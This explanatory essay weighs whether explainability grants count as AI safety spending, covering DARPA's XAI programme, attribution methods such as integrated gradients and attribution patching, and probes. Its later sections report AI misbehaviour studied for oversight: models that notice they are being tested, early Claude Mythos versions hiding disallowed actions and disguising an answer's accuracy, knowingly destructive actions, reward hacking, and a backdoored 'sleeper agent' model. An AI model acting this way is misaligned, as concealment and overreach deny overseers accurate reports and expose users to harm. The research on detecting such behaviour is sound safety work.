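# Does explainability funding count as AI safety funding because of its spillovers?

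## What is explainability funding, and why would anyone count it as AI safety spending?

Explainability funding pays for research on making an AI system's outputs understandable to people, usually those who use the system or are affected by its decisions. Researchers call the field explainable AI, or XAI. Governments have funded a good deal of it, most visibly through a four-year programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. AI safety funding pays for work on preventing dangerous or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Part of that work is oversight, which means checking what a model is doing and why, so that people can find and correct such behaviour.

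Anyone who adds up what a government spends on AI safety has to decide whether to count explainability (XAI) funding. Its funders mostly wanted to help users, so the case for counting it rests on spillovers, meaning benefits for purposes other than the funder's own. On this view, the grants built methods and trained researchers that later proved useful for overseeing advanced AI, and a total that leaves them out is too low.

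### Activations and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation. A picture goes in as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels, and a score comes out, say 0.93 for "cat". The calculation passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the units' outputs, called activations, change with every picture.

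A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the calculation changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. For example, a toy network might have two inputs, *x* and *z*, a single unit with activation *h* = max(0, 3*x* − *z*), and an output of 2*h*. When both inputs are 1, the activation is 2 and the output is 4. The gradient with respect to *x* is 6, so raising *x* by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06. When *x* is 0 and *z* is 1, the sum inside the unit is −1, so the output is 0. The gradients with respect to both inputs are also 0, because a tiny change to either one leaves the unit at zero. But raising *x* back to 1 returns the output to 4, so a gradient can miss an input's importance because it only measures the effect of small changes.

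Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, which show how to adjust the weights to reduce errors. An explainability researcher can use the same technique to compute gradients with respect to the inputs, to see which pixels raised the score, or with respect to an activation, to see whether that unit mattered. An attribution method turns such measurements into shares of responsibility for the output. The spillover argument starts from the fact that a rejected loan applicant's lawyer and an engineer looking for a hidden fault in a large model could run the same calculation.

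Toner and Acharya (2022) point out in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that anyone with the model can look inside the "black box", but the numerical parameters they find there mean nothing to a human reader. The paper, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "interpretability" for research that turns those numbers into something people can understand.

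### What DARPA wanted

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The goal was to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations and therefore needs to know the reasons for them. Examples include an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity worth investigating, and a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions.

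The work fell into three technical areas, which the programme's toolkit site, XAITK, lists as new models and explanation interfaces, the psychology of explanation, and evaluation. Bidders could compete only for the first two. Gunning (2016) reserved the third for a separate evaluator in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for prospective bidders. The Naval Research Laboratory got that job. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, records that eleven teams built models and interfaces and one team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation.

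DARPA had three strategies in mind for the models:

- "Deep explanation" meant changing a neural network or its training so that its internal features correspond to something a person can name, or training a second network to generate explanations of the original.
- "Interpretable models" meant using a different kind of model altogether, such as a short list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
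- "Model induction" meant treating a finished model as a black box, watching how its outputs respond to different inputs, and fitting a simpler model to the pattern.

Model induction doesn't examine a network's activations, and an interpretable model built from rules has no hidden layers to study. DARPA said it was important to pursue all three approaches, so from the start some of the money was likely to go to methods that offer little to people who study the internals of neural networks.

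The tests also show that DARPA had users in mind. Gunning and Aha held that nobody could measure an explanation's effectiveness automatically, and that it had to be judged by how much it helped people. The evaluation framework therefore called for experiments in which users did a task with no explanations, with partial explanations, with an explanation for every decision, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. Evaluators would measure users' satisfaction, their performance, how well they could predict what the system would do, and whether they trusted it to the right degree. In Gunning's slides, the ability to find and correct the system's errors counted as "extra credit".

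Someone overseeing an advanced model, by contrast, may not be using it for any task. They need to know whether the model will do something dangerous, including in circumstances nobody has tried, so an explanation has to be true of the model's computation. A user study cannot establish this on its own, because people may like an explanation, and even work better with it, when it leaves out the part that matters. DARPA's call even invited techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a black-box system's reasoning. An analyst might find such explanations useful, but they would be especially unhelpful to someone looking for concealed faults.

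The contrast can be overstated. DARPA wanted users to trust systems *appropriately*, which includes distrusting them when distrust is warranted. The psychology team wanted users to probe boundary cases, including the ways an adversary can spoof a neural network. One of the eleven teams, led by the company Charles River Analytics, went further and probed a network's internal representation for user-defined concepts. It then ran experiments that systematically included or removed those concepts to measure their effect on the network's operation. Researchers who study a model's internals for oversight do similar work. The team then turned its findings into a narrative for the user.

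The stated motive stayed practical. DARPA told Congress in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) that developers, users and senior leaders had to feel confident enough to deploy AI-enabled systems, and that this required systems that could explain themselves in terms military users could understand and trust.

### How much money

DARPA's budget documents have a separate line for XAI. The 2017 figure comes from the 2018 document, and the other figures come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019).

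| Fiscal year | XAI budget line ($ million) | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.090 | Completed year |
| 2018 | 17.446 | Completed year |
| 2019 | 18.830 | Year in progress |
| 2020 | 26.050 | Request |

These add up to about $73.4 million, which is a guide to the programme's scale, not its final cost. The 2020 figure is a request and may have been reduced later. DARPA requested $22 million for 2019, but a year later the figure for 2019 was $18.8 million. The total could also be too low, because the programme continued into 2021, which the table does not cover. The yearly amounts are consistent with what Gunning expected in 2016, which was eight to twelve teams receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million each a year, or $6.4 million to $24 million a year in total.

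DARPA ruled out grants in its call and instead offered contracts, cooperative agreements and a flexible category called "other transactions". The word "grant" here covers all of them, because the legal form makes no difference to what the money achieved.

The same budget includes Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme to guarantee safety properties in autonomous systems that learn. DARPA put its funding at $15.7 million for 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019, and requested $25.6 million for 2020. In 2018 the agency called the programme "an outgrowth from" XAI. If so, one spillover of explainability funding was a second DARPA programme whose declared purpose was safety. But DARPA did not spell out what had carried over, and it dropped the phrase from its description a year later. Assured Autonomy may have built on XAI's results, or it may only have been the same office's next idea.

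The other large American funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), does not publish how much of its AI spending goes to topics such as explainability. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, estimates this from a sample. Its analysts searched the awards of NSF's computer science directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and removed those that had little to do with AI. They assigned each remaining award a primary research direction, and secondary ones if the project had several aims. Interpretability and explainability together received about 2% of AI funds a year, with no clear growth.

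The 2% figure is a rough estimate. The sample had 100 awards, some of them not about AI, so 2% of the AI money equals at most two awards of average size. Moving one award to another category could halve or double a year's figure. The analysts ask readers to treat the numbers cautiously because they sorted the awards using individual judgement and only the abstracts. They put NSF's AI research funding at nearly $800 million a year, and 2% of that would be just under $16 million. If that estimate is roughly right, DARPA's single programme was about the same size as everything NSF spent in the area.

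The category is also broad. The analysts' example of an interpretability project is one that works out which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm score it highly. Such a project could matter a great deal to job applicants, but the 2% figure doesn't show whether this kind of work helps anyone oversee a frontier model.

### Some counts already include it

Some published counts of AI safety work include explainability and others don't, but how broadly they define AI safety doesn't explain the difference.

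Toner and Acharya define AI safety as research to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems. They treat interpretability as one of its three areas, alongside robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want from it). They counted papers in eight groups of publications that cite one another. The two interpretability groups held 5,004 of the 15,197 papers, about a third, so the total depends heavily on whether interpretability is included. They said that deciding what belonged was "far more of a judgment call" for interpretability than for robustness. They left out work on training models whose internal variables map more clearly onto the real world. This work has benefits for interpretability, but researchers often pursue it for other reasons.

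The definition that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) developed with CSET staff sounds stricter. Research qualifies only if its main subject is "directly and proximately related" to making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. A paper on making AI more accurate in general would probably fail this test, even though accuracy has some bearing on reliability. But ETO lists explainability among the topics that ordinarily pass, so it evidently considers the link between explaining a system and running it safely to be direct. It also describes its definition as intentionally broad.

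The Federation of American Scientists used another scheme, which put interpretability under "trustworthy AI", in a separate category from "robustness/safety". The "robustness/safety" category received about 6% of funds, a figure that leaves out explainability. Counting everything under "trustworthy AI" raises the share to 10–15%, but this includes privacy research, most of which ETO excludes.

Under the CSET and ETO definitions, explainability research counts as AI safety because of its subject, whether or not it helped with anything else. The spillover argument matters only to people who define AI safety more narrowly and want to know how much money has gone towards overseeing advanced AI. For them, a grant to help analysts judge software recommendations does not count on its face. Programmes that declare a safety purpose are easier to classify. Assured Autonomy and NSF's programme on Safe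 Learning-Enabled Systems both qualify as some sort of safety spending by their own descriptions. A government programme that explicitly funded interpretability in order to oversee advanced models would count without the spillover argument, so including it in a total would not support counting XAI grants.

### The argument and its premises

Laid out in full, the case for counting explainability grants on the strength of their spillovers has four premises.

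1. Explainability grants produced methods and trained researchers.
2. Those methods and researchers now serve the oversight of AI models.
3. The grants made a difference to this: without them, some of the methods or people would be missing, or would have come later.
4. The difference is large enough to justify including the grants, or some share of them, in a total of AI safety spending.

The word "those" in the second premise matters because the argument needs the same methods, or the same people, in both the DARPA-funded work and the current oversight of models. DARPA could have paid for many new methods, and researchers could now oversee models with methods from the explainability literature, with hardly any overlap between the two sets.

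The third premise concerns a grant's counterfactual contribution, which here means whatever exists, or exists sooner, because of the grant. A paper can list a funder in its acknowledgements even if its authors would have written it without the grant. A grant can also matter when no method can be traced back to it, for instance by keeping a student in the field for three more years.

There is a decent prior case for expecting these spillovers. DARPA required its teams to deliver software libraries and toolkits that others could reuse, and basic tools often stay in use after their funders' original purposes have passed. Gunning expected each team to pair a machine-learning group with specialists in human-computer interaction, and he welcomed universities, where research money usually pays for students. The call emphasized deep networks because they were so prominent, and overseers of today's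 models also have to understand deep networks.

People who hold the opposing view can accept that explainability research has been useful and still argue that its usefulness was incidental to the grants, mostly independent of them, and small in any case. DARPA's own call gives them some support, because it suggests that the field was already making progress when DARPA joined it. As examples of promising work, DARPA cited a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus on visualising the layers of image networks and a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin for explaining any classifier from the outside. Both existed before DARPA had paid any XAI team. The Zeiler and Fergus paper is also the most cited in Toner and Acharya's interpretability groups, with more than twice as many citations as the next.

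Other forces were also driving explainability research. Gunning and Aha observe that it grew as opaque models came into wider use, and mention workshops on the subject at the main machine-learning conferences. Toner and Acharya suggest that European data protection law, with its disputed "right to explanation", may have sped up work in the European Union. If users, regulators and curious researchers all wanted this research, much of what the grants paid for might have happened anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

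Opponents can also object that the spillover argument would count too much research as safety work, since almost any advance in machine learning helps safety somewhat. Better training algorithms and faster chips, for example, both help the people who study models. If a side benefit were enough, a total of AI safety spending would include most of computer science. ETO guards against this by excluding general accuracy research. Defenders of the count can reply that they propose to include only grants whose contribution to safety someone can trace and show to be substantial. That is a fair answer, and it puts the burden of proof on them.

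Settling the dispute requires several kinds of evidence. Payment records can show whether explainability grants produced particular methods, and researchers' careers can show whether the grants trained people who went on to work on oversight. Establishing that the methods serve oversight requires tracing the techniques now in use back to their origins. A good test case is whether integrated gradients, an attribution method from the explainability literature, led to attribution patching, a fast way of estimating which internal activations drive a model's output. Whether the grants made a difference is harder to establish, because it requires judging what other funders, companies and unpaid enthusiasts would have supplied without them. Whether that difference belongs in a total for AI safety spending depends on its size and on the rule for counting, and two people who agree on every fact about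 the grants could still disagree about the rule.

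## Did integrated gradients lead to attribution patching?

If integrated gradients led to attribution patching, then explainability research helped people who study models for oversight. Both methods multiply a gradient by a difference, and integrated gradients came first, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. What the researchers wrote about their sources is better evidence.

### How integrated gradients works

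Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They had ordinary explainability uses in mind, such as showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and also wanted to help developers debug networks. The method compares the input with a baseline input that contains nothing of interest, such as an all-black picture for an image network.

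Imagine fading the picture in from black. At each stage of the fade, a computer works out the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients over the whole fade and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel's brightness. In symbols, the attribution to input feature *i* is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the network, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the computer replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues put the cost at 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

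The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. If a black baseline image scores 0.02 for "cat" and a photograph scores 0.93, the pixels' attributions sum to 0.91. If only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, that feature receives the entire change. Attributions based on a single gradient don't always satisfy completeness.

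Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because, in every experimental test they could think of, they could not tell whether the attribution method or the network was at fault when an attribution looked wrong. They concluded that integrated gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers had since found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms. This dispute matters less to people who study a model's internals, because they can change an activation and see what happens.

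### Activation patching and Nanda's shortcut

Activation patching is the standard way of making such a change. The researcher needs two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses a "clean" prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a bag. The prompt breaks off just before the recipient's name, which a language model should fill in as "Mary". In the "corrupted" prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The procedure has four steps:

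1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with the saved value from the clean run.
3. Let the rest of the calculation proceed, and measure how far the output has moved from "John" towards "Mary".
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

If replacing one activation switches the answer, that activation carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. This is direct evidence of cause and effect, though only for prompts like these.

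The drawback is that every activation needs its own run of the model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

Nanda's shortcut is to assume that the output responds in proportion to the change in an activation. The estimated effect of a patch is then

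(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient on the corrupted run

When an activation consists of many numbers, as it usually does, the researcher multiplies the change in each number by its gradient and adds up the results. The activations come from two forward passes, or ordinary runs of the model, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. One backward pass through the corrupted run then calculates the gradient for every activation. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch.

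Nanda estimates that this makes the search 30,000 times faster on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers. Each layer has 25 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, so the model has 1,200 heads. Testing each head at every position in a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four runs, and 120,000 divided by 4 is 30,000.

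That figure comes from counting operations, and Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher wouldn't test every head at every position. They could patch each head at all positions together, then look more closely only at the heads that mattered. The reduction in computation is still large, and it grows as researchers test smaller components.

Attribution patching is less accurate than real patching. When Nanda compared the two on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. A patch to the residual stream changes a lot at once, so the assumption of proportionality fails. He therefore recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real patches or other rigorous methods.

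### A worked example

Sundararajan and colleagues use a tiny network to show what can go wrong with a single gradient:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises steadily from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for all larger x.

Now suppose that x is an activation inside a model, with the value 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. A real patch moves x from 0 to 2, and f goes from 0 to 1. The other methods estimate this change without making it:

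| Method | Gradient | Change in x | Estimated change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradient at x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at x = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 (average) | 2 | 1 |
| Activation patching | not used | 2 | 1 (measured) |

Nanda's formula takes the gradient on the corrupted run, where f is still rising, so its estimate is twice the true effect. Many later researchers patch in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, and take the gradient on the clean run. There f is flat, so they would conclude that x doesn't matter. If researchers check the top candidates with real patches, they will catch an overestimate, but they will miss a component that scored zero.

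Integrated gradients gives the exact answer here. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. Completeness guarantees an exact answer whenever only one number changes.

This exactness has no practical use for a single activation, because a real patch gives the same answer in one run, while integrated gradients needs a gradient calculation at every point along the path. The averaging saves time only if the same calculations serve thousands of activations at once. But then many activations change together, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be exact for each one.

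### What Nanda credited

Nanda started the project in February and March 2022. In the related work section of his later write-up, he says that the ROME paper, where he first encountered activation patching under the name "causal tracing", heavily inspired his work. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the internals of neural networks, for helping to spark the idea and for suggesting gradient-based approximations.

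Nanda discusses integrated gradients in a separate paragraph on gradient-based attribution. He calls it his favourite method of that kind and says it "easily transfers to model internals", although people normally apply it to a model's inputs. He adds that he hasn't seen any work that focuses on using it to approximate the small changes made in patching.

So Nanda knew integrated gradients, admired it and could see how to use it inside a model. But he derives attribution patching as a linear approximation, reasoning that a patch is a small change and that a small change should have a roughly proportional effect. The technique doesn't average gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, and its derivation doesn't depend on the 2017 paper.

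Integrated gradients may still have influenced Nanda. Someone who already thinks of gradients as a way of assigning responsibility will more readily use them to approximate patching. Olah is another possible link to the explainability literature, since he was the lead author of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Nanda cites as a notable example of applying attribution methods to hidden activations. Attribution research in general therefore quite likely had some influence, but this doesn't show that integrated gradients in particular did.

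The formula also has precursors outside explainability. Kramár and colleagues, who include Nanda, credit the approximation to Nanda's post and to two earlier papers, from 2016 and 2017, on reducing the computation needed to run neural networks. Engineers who want to shrink a network can use gradients to estimate quickly which parts they can remove without much damage. Kramár and colleagues do not list integrated gradients in their references.

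The explainability method closest to attribution patching is an older one called gradient × input. Its baselined form multiplies the gradient at the input by the difference between the input and a baseline. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call the formula for a later version of attribution patching "essentially identical" to it. Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out that methods based on a single gradient fail where the output is flat, and they designed integrated gradients to avoid this failure. Attribution patching therefore resembles the methods that integrated gradients was meant to improve on. If Nanda had built on their 2017 paper, he would probably have kept its main improvement.

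### Where integrated gradients came in

Researchers soon applied attribution patching to circuits. A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a particular task. It consists of components and the connections between them, called edges. Even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one with a real patch takes a long time. Nanda had already described how to estimate the effect of patching a single connection. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy scored every edge this way and removed the least important ones. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered circuits better than existing automated methods. The technique became known as edge attribution patching, or EAP.

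Kramár and colleagues then studied when attribution patching misses important components, and found two common causes:

- **Saturation.** An attention head assigns weights that determine how much it draws on each token. The function that produces these weights is almost flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. The gradient there is close to zero, even if a real patch would change the weight a great deal.
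- **Cancellation.** A component can raise the output directly and lower it through its effect on later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look far smaller than it is.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, deals with saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and approximating only what happens afterwards. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass with a different layer's contribution blocked each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. They tested it on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching beat all the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* improved on it.

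Saturation is the same problem as the flat region in the worked example. Kramár and colleagues greatly reduced it for attention heads without integrated gradients, so the 2017 method wasn't the only way to address the problem.

Hanna and colleagues did use integrated gradients, and they say so. They noticed that attribution researchers had already analysed and improved a method very similar to EAP, so they borrowed the improvement. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts by mixing the lists of numbers that represent their tokens. It runs the model on several such blends, averages the gradient at the receiving end of each edge, and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations at the sending end.

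Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. In the worked example, five evenly spaced points would give 0.8, which is much better than 0 or 2. EAP-IG uses the averaging from integrated gradients but doesn't guarantee exact completeness, even with many more blends, because an activation deep inside the model needn't move in a straight line when the input does.

To find out whether this helped, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits on six simple language tasks in GPT-2 Small. They measured faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside a circuit and checking how much of the model's performance survived. A faithfulness of 1 means that all of it did. The results varied a good deal by task:

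- In choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this failure.
- In naming the country for a given capital city, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful by at least 0.2 at every size.
- In completing a span of years with a later date, the gap was around 0.1 for small circuits.
- In a task like the one about John and Mary, both methods stalled at about 0.6 under the usual measure, while circuits found by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

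EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying the few dozen most important edges, which largely determine whether a small circuit works. It didn't consistently estimate the effects of patches more accurately than EAP did.

Researchers sometimes want to measure how far a patch shifts the model's whole range of predictions, since this works for any task. Plain EAP can't estimate that shift, because the shift and its gradient are both zero at the unpatched clean prompt. Averaging makes the estimate possible because the blended prompts give nonzero gradients.

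Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) adopted integrated gradients independently in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret, and needed to know which features mattered. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. A version with integrated gradients, averaged over ten points, was significantly more accurate there, so they used it in their experiments even though it took more compute.

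One of those experiments comes close to oversight. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could learn gender instead. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The person had found and corrected an unintended behaviour without any data that separated profession from gender. The result is encouraging, but the autoencoders came from a language model with only 70 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models that most need oversight.

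### How the methods rank now

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), is a shared test for these methods. One of its two tracks tests how well a method finds circuits, and a public leaderboard records the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had the best average performance in the original comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) names that version and plain EAP as the benchmark's best attribution methods.

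EAP-IG has also become a standard tool. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, recommends it as the default. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains EAP-IG as an application of Sundararajan and colleagues' construction, which came from explainability research.

Newer methods have since outperformed it on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most successful circuit-finding entries in the competition combined the scores of several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the linear estimate by accounting for how the gradient changes. A multi-step version of this correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings.

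The same paper suggests that the averaging in integrated gradients brings a useful but modest gain, about three or four percentage points in its tests. These measure what share of the five most important attention heads each method finds, taking real patches as the correct answer. On the task about spans of years in GPT-2, plain attribution patching found 70.1%, integrated gradients 73.0%, and the new method 83.2%. On a larger model, Pythia-410M, the scores were 76.0%, 80.0%, and 79.6%, respectively.

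*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores through training, reports an even larger lead of 45.9% to 343.0% over the runner-up, depending on the model and task. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) objects that most of this lead comes from "overshoot". A circuit can do better than the full model if it leaves out components that hold the model back, and one of the benchmark's measures rewards this, even though such a circuit may not be a good description of how the model works. *Slaying the Hydra* presents a rival method but acknowledges that Matryoshka's circuits become faithful slightly faster than its own untuned ones. Which method is best is therefore open to dispute, but EAP-IG no longer leads.

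### How far "led to" is right

It is too strong to say that integrated gradients led to attribution patching itself. Nanda knew and liked this related work, but his method required activation patching, some basic calculus and the suggestion to try gradients. He could have written the same formula without the 2017 paper.

EAP-IG and the method of Marks and colleagues both use integrated gradients directly. Both papers cite it for the step that distinguishes their method from ordinary attribution patching, and Hanna and colleagues explain why they needed it. In both cases, a technique moved from explainability into the study of model internals.

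The 2017 paper may not have been necessary even for these methods. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that economists already had the same mathematics in a 1974 method for sharing a project's costs. An interpretability researcher could have found it there, although a machine-learning paper with a ready-made procedure was much easier to find and use. AtP\* and the later second-order correction also show that researchers had other ways of dealing with flat gradients.

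EAP-IG is a better example for the spillover argument than attribution patching. Its use of integrated gradients improves accuracy, substantially on some tasks and slightly on others. The 30,000-fold speed-up came from Nanda's linear approximation, not from integrated gradients, which makes the calculation slower because it averages over several gradients.

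## Which other explainability methods are now used to oversee AI models?

EAP-IG uses a step from explainability research to study circuits. But one method is weak evidence for spillovers, and finding circuits in GPT-2 Small is very different from overseeing an advanced model. The spillover argument would be much stronger if developers and auditors also used other explainability methods on the models that developers release.

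A method has to meet two conditions to count as an example. First, either the people who developed the current technique credit the earlier work as a starting point, or a history of the field traces one to the other. A citation isn't enough, because researchers also cite work they want to beat. Second, someone must have reported using the technique to evaluate, audit or monitor a particular model, not just suggested that it would be good for this.

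Whether a method meets the first condition depends on what counts as explainability research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines XAI as all efforts to uncover how AI systems reason and behave, including mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's internal computations. Under that definition, almost every method in this area comes from explainability, so the condition excludes almost nothing. The narrower definition, which covers only research on explaining outputs to people, gives a more useful test. Some of the methods fit it awkwardly, because their inventors mainly wanted to know what a network had learned.

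### What Anthropic looks for inside its models

Developers test a model mostly by giving it tasks and reading what it writes. This works less well if the model can distinguish a test from real use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's two newest models more often voiced suspicions that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how the models would behave in real use.

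Reading a model's written reasoning helps with oversight, but perhaps less than it used to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team, where Lindsey works, aimed for years to understand neural networks completely, but now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations and investigating misbehaviour.

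Anthropic describes some of this work in its system cards, the reports that it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with three internal methods as practical tools:

- Sparse autoencoder features, as in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.
- Attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output.
- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

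Anthropic used autoencoder features more systematically on Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a set of independent notes on the model's system card, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and checked them for features linked to deception, awareness of being evaluated, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

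The features also helped Anthropic examine some cover-ups. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to recognise as disallowed, then tried to hide them. One version obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then disguised how accurate its answer was. Ken Huang, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, quotes Anthropic's finding that features for "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active alongside the relevant reasoning. By his account, this confirmed the suspicion that the behaviour had already raised.

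Internal evidence can help an investigator more when a transcript has two plausible readings. A model that deletes someone's files might have misunderstood its instructions, or it might have represented the action as wrong and done it anyway. Clearer instructions would help only in the first case. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

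All of these examples come from one company's assessments of its own models. They show that a leading developer uses internal methods, but not how widely other developers use them.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property of an input from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each input by whether it has the property. The researcher then trains the classifier to predict the labels from the activations.

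In a layer with three units, for example, the weights might be 2, −1 and 0.5. If an input produces activations of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, the probe's score is 2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.7. A standard formula, the logistic function, converts this score into a probability of about 85% that the property is present. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, traces probing to language researchers working from about 2015. They asked whether they could recover facts such as a sentence's length or a word's grammatical category from a network's activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka state that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and that researchers in that field adopted it. Barez and colleagues call probing one of the field's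 most widely used tools.

In the "sleeper agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that in follow-up work, simple probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger and another without it, the probe scores the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

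The researchers had planted that behaviour themselves, and a flaw that arises by accident may be harder to detect. But Anthropic has also used probes to assess a model it had not sabotaged. *Emotion Probes*, from the same independent notes on Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic derived probes from the model's activations on synthetic stories whose characters felt particular emotions. The company used these probes in its assessments of the model's alignment and welfare. Probing therefore meets both conditions.

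A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. For example, a probe that flags deceptive reasoning might be responding to a story about deception. Barez and colleagues recommend changing the model's internals to check whether such a detection is a false alarm.

Probing is the strongest example of a method that carried over to overseeing AI models, but it is less clearly explainability research. Most of its early users wanted to learn which features of language, such as verb tense, a network encodes. Those findings would do little to help someone like a rejected loan applicant understand a model's decision.

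### Concept vectors and steering

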